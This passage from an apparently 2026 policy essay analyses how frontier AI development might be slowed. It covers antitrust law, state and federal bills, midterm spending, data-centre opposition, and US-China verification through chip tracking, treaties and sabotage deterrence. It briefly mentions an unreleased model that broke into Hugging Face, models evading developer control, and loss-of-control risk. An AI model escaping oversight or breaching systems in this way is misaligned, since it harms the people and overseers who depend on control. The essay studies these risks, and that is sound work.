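Some readers think the sevenfold figure exaggerates the change. On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once. On this account, the loss fell quickly because OpenAI was catching up, and it should fall more slowly once OpenAI runs out of old ideas to apply. Another user, nostalgebraist, looks at general capability instead of loss, and writes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI and Anthropic each had a single speedup of roughly two times, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. If so, the speedups may come from each company learning to use reinforcement learning on a large scale, and needn't mean that AI is accelerating its own development.

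These are good reasons to doubt that progress will keep accelerating, but neither user claims that it has slowed since September. The acceleration in OpenAI's data began in about February, and gw notes that outsiders estimate the largest training runs take three to four months, so a decision in September to slow down might barely show in a model released in November. No public measure appears to show a slowdown yet, and it would be too early to expect one.

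OpenAI has made some sacrifices that are easier to see. It paused some training after the Hugging Face breach, and it said it would not sell shares to the public in 2026 while it continued its safety work, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). But OpenAI took both steps alone, and neither depended on what a rival did.

### Antitrust law

American law makes it risky for competitors to agree to slow down. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that restrain trade, and an agreement to delay better products is close to the standard example of one. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. The carmakers settled and promised to stop.

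A safety motive may not protect such an agreement from antitrust law. An association of engineers banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down the ban and held that companies can't defend an agreement by saying that competition itself is harmful. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making much the same argument.

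Without an exemption, companies can still lobby the government together, and they can usually set technical safety standards together if the process is open and doesn't exclude rivals. Each can also adopt a limit of its own. Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal as one that companies could take up "individually", and that wording may reflect legal advice. But a public offer to slow down if others do can look like an invitation to collude, and rivals have less reason to trust a limit that a company could drop at any time.

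Amodei wrote that some of the most useful coordination is "legally challenging" and will need government support. Altman said that OpenAI didn't have to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. Both can be right, because evaluators and shared measurements are probably lawful today, but a joint cap on training probably isn't. The government has ways to permit such agreements. During the Covid-19 pandemic, it used the Defense Production Act to let competing medical suppliers coordinate. To do the same for AI, the Trump administration would have to help enable a slowdown that the president opposes.

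### Companies outside the agreement

Even a lawful agreement among the six signers of the Accord would leave out every Chinese developer, as well as companies such as Mistral in France. How much this matters depends on how far behind the outsiders are. If they are nine months behind, the upper end of the estimate for Chinese models, and the American companies halve their pace while the outsiders maintain theirs, the outsiders would catch up after 18 months. The American companies could use that time to work on safety.

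They may have longer than that, because outsiders make some of their progress by copying the leaders. One method is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one. If the leaders slow down, outsiders have less to copy. Amodei has called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, which would slow outsiders further without requiring their agreement.

An agreement to slow down is harder to apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A company can stop training and withdraw a model from its own servers, but it can't recall copies that thousands of people have downloaded. Axios reports that such models are closing the gap with the leaders and putting advanced capabilities beyond the control of any one company or government. An agreement would have to restrict their release in advance, but many people in the industry think openness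 is good for both safety and competition. In July, days before the employees' letter, a group of companies published a letter defending open-weight models. Anthropic didn't sign it, as Willison noted on his blog, and replied three days later that it had never advocated banning such models.

### Who gains from slowing down together?

Many people suspect that the leading companies want a slowdown in order to keep their lead. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya said that Amodei was arguing for an end to open source and for putting "enormous technological and economic power" in Anthropic's hands. Anthropic called for the option to pause in June, days after it had confidentially filed to sell shares. Critics can also cite Amodei's own statement that a coordinated slowdown would buy time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

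The companies answer that they have made real sacrifices. Anthropic has let in evaluators who publicly disagreed with it, and Pachocki said that publishing OpenAI's figures showed competitors more clearly where the company stood. Altman has said that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". These replies make it less likely that the whole effort is a pretence, but a company can be sincere about the danger and still prefer the kind of slowdown that suits it.

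An agreement to slow down protects the leader's advantage if it limits the rate of progress, but lets followers catch up if it limits the level of capability. Suppose the leader has a capability score of 100, a follower has 80, and each gains 20 points a year. If both agree to halve their pace, the leader stays 20 points ahead. If they agree instead that nobody may pass 110 until safety research reaches a milestone, the leader has to stop after six months and the follower draws level a year later.

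Amodei's essay asked for limits on the rate, and Pachocki proposed limits on the level. If Anthropic is ahead, as Karpf believes, each proposal suits the company it came from. That may be a coincidence, and Kaplan's objections to a limit on loss are sound whoever benefits from them. But if the leading company accepted a fixed ceiling, knowing that its rivals would use the wait to catch up, that would do more than another essay to ease the suspicion of self-interest.

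## Laws and elections that could enforce a refusal

The leading company would lose less from a ceiling on AI capabilities if the law imposed it on every rival too. In the earlier game between two developers, with the damage from a disaster at 200, a developer gets 25 more by hurrying than by being careful if its rival is careful, and 45 more if its rival hurries. If the law imposed a fine above 45 for hurrying, each developer would do better by being careful, whatever its rival did. Both would then be careful, so neither would pay the fine, and each could expect 45 instead of the 25 it would get if both hurried.

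The fine has to be larger if developers might escape it. If a regulator catches half of those who hurry, the fine would have to be more than 90, almost the whole prize of 100.

Fines under American AI safety laws are far smaller. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York can fine the same amount for a first violation. A developer with revenue of $50 billion a year, roughly the size of OpenAI or Anthropic in 2026, takes in $1 million in less than eleven minutes. On the earlier estimate, a two-week delay would cost a company worth $2 trillion about $7 billion, or 7,000 times the fine. If a law with such a fine required a two-week wait, a company that cared only about money would release without waiting and pay the fine. Companies do have other reasons to obey, since breaking the law can hurt their reputation and help people who sue them.

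A company also can't escape a law by moving its offices if the law covers everyone who sells in the state. It would have to stop selling there. Suppose that would permanently cost it 10% of its business. If its owners expect a return of 10% a year, delaying all its profits by 13 months would cost about the same, so they wouldn't leave to avoid a shorter delay. California and the European Union, with their large markets, can therefore require a good deal of caution, while a small state can require much less. Neither can bind a foreign developer that sells nothing there, and that developer can catch up while the others wait.

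### How far each kind of law lets society say no

Disclosure rules and incident reports inform the public about a danger, and audits let an outsider check a company's claims. None of these measures stops the company from going ahead, but they can lead to a refusal because legislators and courts need to know about a danger before they can act on it.

Liability makes a company pay for harm after it has happened. In American tort law, victims can usually win damages if a company failed to take reasonable care. Garekar reports that David Sacks, who opposes new rules, told the AI companies they already face "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enable a damaging cyberattack. Liability gives companies a real incentive to prevent moderate harm, but a company can't pay out more than it is worth, and nobody would be left to sue after an extinction. American regulators value a life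 at $10 million, so a disaster that killed a million people would do $10 trillion of harm. A company worth $2 trillion could pay at most a fifth of that.

Compulsory insurance would make companies pay for the risk in advance. An insurer that saw a 1% chance each year of $100 billion in damage would charge at least $1 billion a year, and it would want to inspect the company's precautions. American nuclear operators have had to carry insurance since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The same law limits how much they can owe, because private insurers wouldn't cover the worst accidents. Insurers would probably also refuse to cover the worst AI disasters, and they have no past disasters on which to base a price.

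The remaining tools let society refuse a risk before anyone takes it. With licensing, a company needs permission to train or release a model. A limit on pace slows the work, and a prohibition bans it. The main laws written for frontier AI, three state laws and the EU's AI Act, mostly require only disclosure, incident reports and audits.

| Law | Start date | Main duties | Can a regulator stop a model? |
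|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027; audits from 2028 | Similar to the other two, plus a yearly independent audit | No |
| EU AI Act | August 2025 for general-purpose models; fines from August 2026 | Assess and reduce large-scale risks; report serious incidents; keep the model secure | Yes, but only in the EU market |

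The law firm Morrison Foerster says Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of large frontier developers. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further than any of the three. It would have forbidden companies to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a weaker version before signing it.

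The European Commission has stronger powers. It can fine the maker of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, or $1.5 billion for a company with revenue of $50 billion. It can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But the AI Act exempts research and development before a model goes on the market. A company could train a model in Texas without selling it in Europe, and Europeans might still be harmed if the company lost control of it.

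In June 2026, the US government used export controls to ban two of Anthropic's models, because no AI safety law gave it the power. So officials can act quickly when they want to, even without such a law. However, export controls don't require officials to act when a model is dangerous, and an administration could use these controls against a company it dislikes.

### Amodei's principles and a speed limit in California

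On November 30, Amodei proposed a federal law that would go much further than any of the state laws. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises its five principles:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they start to train a frontier model or use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. The government or licensed testers would examine models, with the power to block both releases and internal training.
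3. Companies would have to host embedded evaluators.
4. Companies would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
5. Once a model's capabilities reached a set threshold, its developer couldn't continue training or deploy it without matching gains in safety and security.

The second and fifth principles come close to licensing, and the fourth is a limit on pace. Amodei suggests a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a wait of only 14 days. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that waited 90 days alone could lose most of its lead. A law that required its rivals to wait too would let it keep that lead.

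Amodei also wants the federal law mainly to set minimum standards, so that states could add stricter rules in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points and argues that liability is vital but can't ensure safety on its own.

California may limit the pace of AI development before Congress does. On December 8, state senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. It would cap the share of computing power that the largest developers can use for frontier research, and make them wait before using a new model to automate that research. Both limits would start on April 1, 2027, for companies that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the previous year. The bill doesn't yet give the size of the cap or the length of the wait.

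Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who advised one of the bill's co-sponsors, support it in *Analyzing SB 27*. They think it could gain about a year, an estimate they call optimistic, and describe several ways around it. Both limits exempt models trained with fewer than 10^25 arithmetic operations, but training methods are improving so fast that a new model below that threshold might outperform the older, larger models the company could still use. A start-up could do the restricted research with a big developer's model, and the results might reach the developer. No independent party would have to check the companies' figures until October 2028, eighteen months after the limits begin.

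SB 27 also leaves part of its penalty blank. It would allow a daily fine of $1 million or a percentage of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, but doesn't specify the percentage. At $1 million a day, a company that ignored a 14-day wait would pay $14 million. At 1% of revenue a day, a company with revenue of $50 billion would pay $7 billion, which matches the earlier estimate of the cost of a complete two-week delay. The required wait would cost less than a complete delay because the company could still sell the model and use it for safety work. A fine of 1% a day would therefore probably be enough to deter violations if the state could detect them.

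### The bills in Congress

The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which has the support of representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that it would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that vary by developer size. It would also replace state rules on frontier AI with a national standard. In June, Obernolte and Trahan had released a draft that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained then that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

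Anthropic circulated a rival draft, which Politico published in October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Draft AI Safety Bill Pitched to Congress* (2026) reports that the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's control. Any loss of control that threatened a whole society would easily exceed those thresholds, but it would be harder to prove that the risk was imminent, particularly if the evidence was a worrying result in a laboratory test.

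Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, also objects that under Anthropic's draft bill the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model. The court would consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public, but the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm from not blocking it. Evaluators could certify themselves. The draft would also override AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, and stop state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim thinks the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in its rules on security and automated research, but is much weaker overall.

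The draft is hard to reconcile with Amodei's essay six weeks later, in which he asked for a floor under state laws and a power to block even internal training. Amodei has since said that his staff went beyond their task and that he hadn't read the text, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). But in October, an Anthropic spokesperson said the draft represented proposals the company had been advocating since June. Anthropic's lobbying in the new Congress will be better evidence of its position than either document.

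None of these proposals has become law. Eleven AI bills passed committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Some House Democrats asked the Speaker to delay the autumn recess until Congress passed AI safeguards (CBS News, 2026, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*).

### The case against these laws

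Sacks called Amodei's appeal "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies use rules to keep out newer ones. This can happen even if the companies are sincere. A $5 million audit would cost 0.01% of revenue for a developer with revenue of $50 billion, but 10% for a start-up with $50 million. Most of the proposals avoid this problem by exempting small companies. New York's law, for example, covers developers with revenue above $500 million. But these exemptions would also apply to a small company that built a dangerous model.

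Another objection is that legislators can't write good rules for a technology that changes every few months. SB 27's exemption for smaller models, for example, might be out of date before the law takes effect. Opponents conclude that Congress should do less. Hashim concludes the opposite, and criticises Anthropic's draft because it never lets the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. But a regulator that can rewrite the rules also has more power to abuse.

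In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours small government, Londono (2026) wants light regulation that addresses the main concerns without sacrificing innovation. That would be sensible if the main danger were fraud or faulty products, which people can correct later, but it is less convincing for loss of control, which they might not be able to correct. A rule that delays AI also delays any cures it would bring, though, so the rule's supporters have to show that the delay makes people safer.

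### Why a worried majority can lose

Large majorities tell pollsters they want safety standards for AI, but few voters rank AI among their top issues. A senator who votes against an AI safety law therefore risks losing little support. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a safety law would cost five companies $2 billion each and be worth $100 to each of 250 million adults. The public would gain $25 billion and the companies would lose $10 billion, but each company would have good reason to hire lobbyists and hardly any adult would.

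Much of the industry's money went to Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. These are political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The network started in August 2025 with about $100 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was also among the biggest donors. The network supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws.

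Overriding state AI laws would help companies that oppose regulation, because otherwise they have to win in every large state as well as in Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A respectable argument for an override is that one national rule would bind every American developer equally. But a national law that required little of developers could leave the public with less power to refuse large AI risks than it had before.

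Olson's theory fits AI imperfectly because the industry is split. Anthropic is a major backer of Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards. Neither network did well in the November 2026 elections.

### What the midterms showed

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, and their biggest fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Leading the Future helped defeat Bores, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also supported AI rules and had campaigned on AI safety. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

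The networks were more careful in the general election. In late October, The Intercept found that only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The most Leading the Future spent in a competitive race was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, counts $250 million spent by the AI and cryptocurrency industries together, and finds that most of the money in competitive races went to losing candidates.

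The 2026 midterm results make it harder to believe that AI companies can buy elections, but they are weak evidence that voters wanted strict AI laws. The Democrats won what WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) calls a "blue tidal wave", and most Republicans in the closest races lost whether their money came from opponents or supporters of regulation. Smith (2026) notes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that AI was rarely the main campaign issue. A better test of whether AI money affects elections would compare similar districts where candidates received very different amounts of it.

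Money can also influence politicians without winning elections. A state legislator who watched a committee spend $8 million against Bores may decide to work on something else. White argues that much of the cryptocurrency committees' power in Congress comes from such fear, and that their losses have weakened it. The same may be true of Leading the Future, though it still has more than $20 million to spend.

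Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, but Trump can veto their bills, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. A strong law will need many Republican votes or a place in a larger bill that Trump wants to sign. Congress can investigate without his agreement, and WilmerHale, a law firm that advises AI companies, expects far more investigations. It tells companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that their promises match what they tell Congress and regulators. This might lead companies to keep more of their promises, but also to make fewer.

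### Saying no to data centres

Voters were much clearer about data centres, rejecting them in 40 of 41 ballot measures at the midterms. Campaigners had blocked or delayed dozens of projects earlier in the year.

Some local governments have also adopted moratoriums, which pause new data centres while officials write rules for them. St. Charles, Missouri, adopted a one-year moratorium in August 2025. When a moratorium ends, the town may allow data centres on stricter conditions. The number of moratoriums is a poor guide to how much they slow AI, because a county can adopt one even if nobody was planning to build there. The ballot measures and blocked projects are better evidence that people are refusing something companies want.

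Local opponents of a data centre have an advantage over national campaigners, who have to get a new law through Congress to limit AI. The company usually can't build until it persuades local authorities to give permission. Every competitor needs the same permission, and neighbours who expect higher electricity bills have a strong reason to attend the meetings where officials decide.

Most of these voters are probably objecting to local costs, such as higher electricity bills, and politicians have responded to those. In September, while the AI safety bills were still pending, the House passed a bill that would require state regulators to consider charging data centres the full cost of the new power they need.

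Some voters may still have opposed the data centre because they fear AI and have few other chances to vote against it. A pollster could test this by describing the same building to two randomly chosen groups, telling one that it would train advanced AI and the other that it would store films and photographs. If both groups opposed it equally, the main objection would be to the building itself.

Local opposition, whatever its motive, would have to be very widespread to slow AI much. If it left developers with 10% less computing power than they would otherwise have had, and their computing power doubled every year, they would reach any given level less than two months late. The delay would be shorter if companies built the rejected data centres elsewhere.

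## Agreements between rival states and how they could be checked

A country that slows its own AI companies has to worry about what its rival's companies are doing. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that the two governments don't need trust if they have shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. But each would still need to be confident enough that the other was also holding back, which means being able to catch a violation early enough to respond.

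Suppose two countries agree to develop AI at half its present speed, and one secretly carries on at full speed. Every month, it gains half a month of progress on the other. If the other country takes six months to notice and three more to get its own developers back to full speed, the cheater gains four and a half months. In general, it gains

(v − p) × (d + r)

where v is the cheater's speed and p the agreed speed, both as multiples of today's, d is the time it takes to detect the cheating, and r is the time it takes to respond.

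If the United States is nine months ahead of China, it would still be ahead after China had cheated on this scale, while the same cheating by the United States would leave China thirteen and a half months behind.

Automated research would leave much less time to detect a secret project. A project that used AI to work at ten times today's speed would gain nine and a half months for every month it ran, erasing a nine-month lead in under a month. A slowdown would therefore be easier to enforce before AI can do most AI research.

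### Finding the chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) defines verification as checking whether a claim is true, such as a country's claim that it has kept an agreement. Claims about new chips are among the easiest to check because few companies can make the chips. ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, and three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

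In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue that inspectors could follow every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. If inspectors couldn't track a factory's output, governments could halt production there. China makes some chips of its own, so it would have to let inspectors into its factories too.

Chips that already exist are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory estimate that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but had identified the buildings that house only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the rest and leave about a million unaccounted for. If each of those were as powerful as an H100, together they would have almost the capacity of Colossus 2.

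Whether anyone could find a hidden data centre depends mostly on its size.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | What an observer could see from above | If the owner tries to hide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling equipment | Difficult to hide, but possible |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers far too big for the building | Could escape notice |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket | Would probably escape notice |
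| 100 | 0.1 MW | Almost nothing; it fits in a 12-metre container | Would almost certainly escape notice |

The 10 MW threshold comes from one study, in which software that examined satellite images found every data centre above that size and missed all of those below it. The study included only four of the smaller data centres, and intelligence agencies can probably do better than its software.

Electricity records could help a country find its rival's data centres, because a data centre draws nearly the same power day and night. But aluminium smelters and cryptocurrency mines do too, and the rival has to agree to hand over its records. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) separates methods that a country can use alone, such as satellites, from those that need its rival's cooperation. Spies and whistleblowers are useful because they don't need the rival government's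 permission.

Some of these methods weaken more than others when training needs less computing. If the computing needed for a dangerous model fell threefold every year, a model that took 100,000 chips today would take about 11,000 in two years and 3,700 in three. A site that small would be hard to find in satellite images. Developers are also learning to train a model across distant data centres linked by slow connections, so a country might spread 100,000 chips over a hundred buildings that each look like a supermarket.

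Chip tracking is more reliable than searching for hidden sites, since inspectors follow each chip wherever it goes. It would fail if developers could train dangerous models on the graphics cards in gaming computers, which nobody tracks. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden sites is likely to fail before chip tracking does.

Hidden computing is less of a threat to a slowdown than to a pause. A secret site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would have about 9% of Colossus 2's capacity. If progress depended only on computing power, the site would fall behind a developer openly using Colossus 2 at half speed. Under a pause, the same site would gain each year about a month of progress at Colossus 2's full speed. This estimate is crude because progress also depends on ideas, but a pause lasting decades would need much better detection than one lasting a year.

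### Checking what the chips are doing

A satellite can show that a data centre is running, but not whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. Developers could report their large training runs, and inspectors could compare the reports with the computing capacity of the chips on site. A site with 100,000 H100s working at 40% of their maximum speed can do about 2 × 10^26 operations in two months. If its owner reports only one training run of 10^26 operations in that time, inspectors can ask how the other half of the capacity was used.

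They could also check the report. The developer would save copies of the model throughout training, and inspectors would rerun randomly chosen segments of the training to see whether the results matched. If the developer had faked 5% of the segments, rerunning 60 of them would catch it about 95% of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten propose adding tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and security features on the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists up to a hundred measures, though many still need engineering work.

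Reinforcement learning makes inspection harder because the model spends much of this training stage producing answers, which can look from outside like serving customers. To tell the two apart, inspectors might have to see the work itself, and a developer would fear that the inspectors would steal it.

Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. That may work among American companies, which can accept the same assessor. But the Chinese government would have little reason to believe an American team's report on Anthropic, and Anthropic would be very unlikely to give a Chinese team company laptops. The two countries could form joint teams, or use equipment that both had examined and that reported only whether a site was within the limits. Koopmanschap and Barten don't work out how the two countries would check each other's enforcement, which may be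 the hardest part.

If everything else fails, inspectors can switch the chips off and check that they stay off. A pause is therefore easier to verify than a slowdown at known sites, although a slowdown is more robust to hidden sites.

### Amodei's ladder

The third step of Amodei's September plan is coordination with authoritarian governments. ABC News reports that he listed several possible agreements, starting with the one he thinks most feasible.

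Two rival states could agree to ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as producing biological weapons or letting users produce them. The ban would be nearly impossible to verify, because asking a model for help with a pathogen takes little computing. But neither government would gain much by breaking it, and both would suffer if terrorists got such help. The ban's main weakness is that it covers misuse but not loss of control over AI.

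The next possible agreement is to test models before release for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, possibly through a global standards body. Each country could check the other's results by running the same tests on the released model. But testing just before release may be too late. The model that broke into Hugging Face had not been released, and a government might never release its most dangerous system.

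A speed limit on recursive self-improvement is harder still. Amodei says that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage and could make AI much safer. He compares such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

The comparison with nuclear arms control is weak on verification, because satellites could count missile silos but can't measure the speed of research. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic has said it will delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. China couldn't confirm this by watching Anthropic's data centres, and would have to take the company's word for it.

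China may also dislike the terms. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that China won't accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. A speed limit that slowed both countries equally would keep it there, while a ceiling on capabilities would let it catch up. Salib and Goldstein want the United States to seek a mutual deal by threatening to slow China's AI development. The obvious way to slow it is to withhold chips. But China will make concessions only if it believes the United States would ease the pressure in return, and Amodei wants to keep export controls even while the countries cooperate.

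A cruder limit might be easier to check. *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes capping how many gigawatts of new data centres each country can build. A gigawatt powers roughly a million H100 chips, so satellites could spot a large violation without inspectors. The cap would allow more computing as chips became more efficient, and it wouldn't stop developers from finding better methods. An equal cap on new building would preserve America's large lead in computing, so China would probably ask for a bigger allowance.

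The United States could adopt serious domestic rules before seeking an international agreement. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues earlier published a plan with the reverse order, but in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) they now think it may be better to start with domestic rules. This would give the United States working inspections to show China, but the country would also give up some of what it could offer in a negotiation.

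### A treaty against superintelligence

Others think a speed limit would only postpone the disaster. In 2025 Aaron Scher and colleagues drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. As Koopmanschap and Barten summarise it, the draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, monitor those above 10^22, and supervise groups of more than about 16 H100 chips. Two other proposals, *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*, would ban training only above 10^27 operations and require a licence above 10^25.

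A ban on building superintelligence has two advantages over a limit on the pace of AI research. Nobody would have to measure that pace, and China wouldn't have to accept second place to the United States, because neither country would be building superintelligence.

Enforcement depends heavily on the level of the ban. An H100 running at 40% of its maximum speed does about 4 × 10^14 operations a second.

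| Chips at a hidden site | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Time to reach 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 9.5 months |

A country could break the stricter ban in a month at a site that satellites would probably miss, while breaking the looser one in less than a year would require a site that is difficult to hide. But the looser ban would permit models trained with many times the computing used for GPT-4 (about 2 × 10^25 operations, by Epoch AI's estimate), and methods have improved since then. Scher and colleagues chose a limit low enough to leave a margin for such improvements, but violations of a limit that low are harder to detect reliably.

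The strict version would also restrict much ordinary research, since many universities and small companies can afford sixteen H100s. As training got cheaper, governments would have to lower the limit, restrict research into better methods, or accept a growing risk. They would also give up any medical advances superintelligence might bring, without knowing when they could safely lift the ban. People who think superintelligence would probably kill everyone will accept all this, but people who put the risk at 1% may not.

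### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think fear might restrain governments even without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they describe "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM), named after mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, no country would try to gain sole control of superintelligence because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs, and go as far as bombing data centres.

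MAIM doesn't depend on trust or on a rival's consent to inspections. Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that it describes the situation countries are already in, since any major power would try to stop another from gaining the means to defeat it.

However, a country has to detect a dangerous project before it can sabotage it. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but better software could turn a useful AI project into a decisive one without any visible change to the building. A government that waits for proof may act too late, but acting on suspicion may start a war over a false alarm. Rendall and colleagues' doubt that leaders would bomb a nuclear power applies here too.

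Sabotage may only delay an AI project. A developer can keep copies of its model elsewhere, and after one attack it would have good reason to bury its data centres and spread them out, which would make the next project harder to find.

MAIM is also poorly suited to preventing loss of control. It gives a country a reason not to get far ahead, but two countries that stayed level could both keep building dangerous systems without provoking an attack.

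Supporters of threatening sabotage can fairly reply that treaties need a punishment too. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open what should happen after inspectors catch a violator, and the threat of sabotage is one possible answer. The threat would be less dangerous if governments agreed beforehand on which actions would provoke sabotage.

### What governments have put in writing

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had met three times in 2026 by late November. China announced a dialogue on AI after their May summit in Beijing, but the United States at first issued no similar statement, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

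After Xi visited Washington in September, the White House and China's State Council made written commitments in nearly identical statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). They agreed to hold a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The American text calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" only because Trump calls all AI "super intelligence". The countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026)).

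A channel for reporting AI incidents could stop one country from mistaking an escaped AI system for a deliberate attack. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it isn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to report. Nearly two months later, no one had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A government that used the channel would also be admitting that it had lost control of something.

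Trump's remarks to reporters the day after the White House announcement were less cooperative. He said that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes", that he "would rather not integrate" with China on AI, and that he and Xi hadn't spent much time on the subject (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026)).

By November 11, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the dialogue had begun, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The United States had tightened its chip export limits just before the meeting, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech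 disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the chip dispute remained unresolved.

The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. Neither side has explained how it would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). In November 2024, by contrast, the White House stated in writing that President Biden and Xi wanted humans to control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

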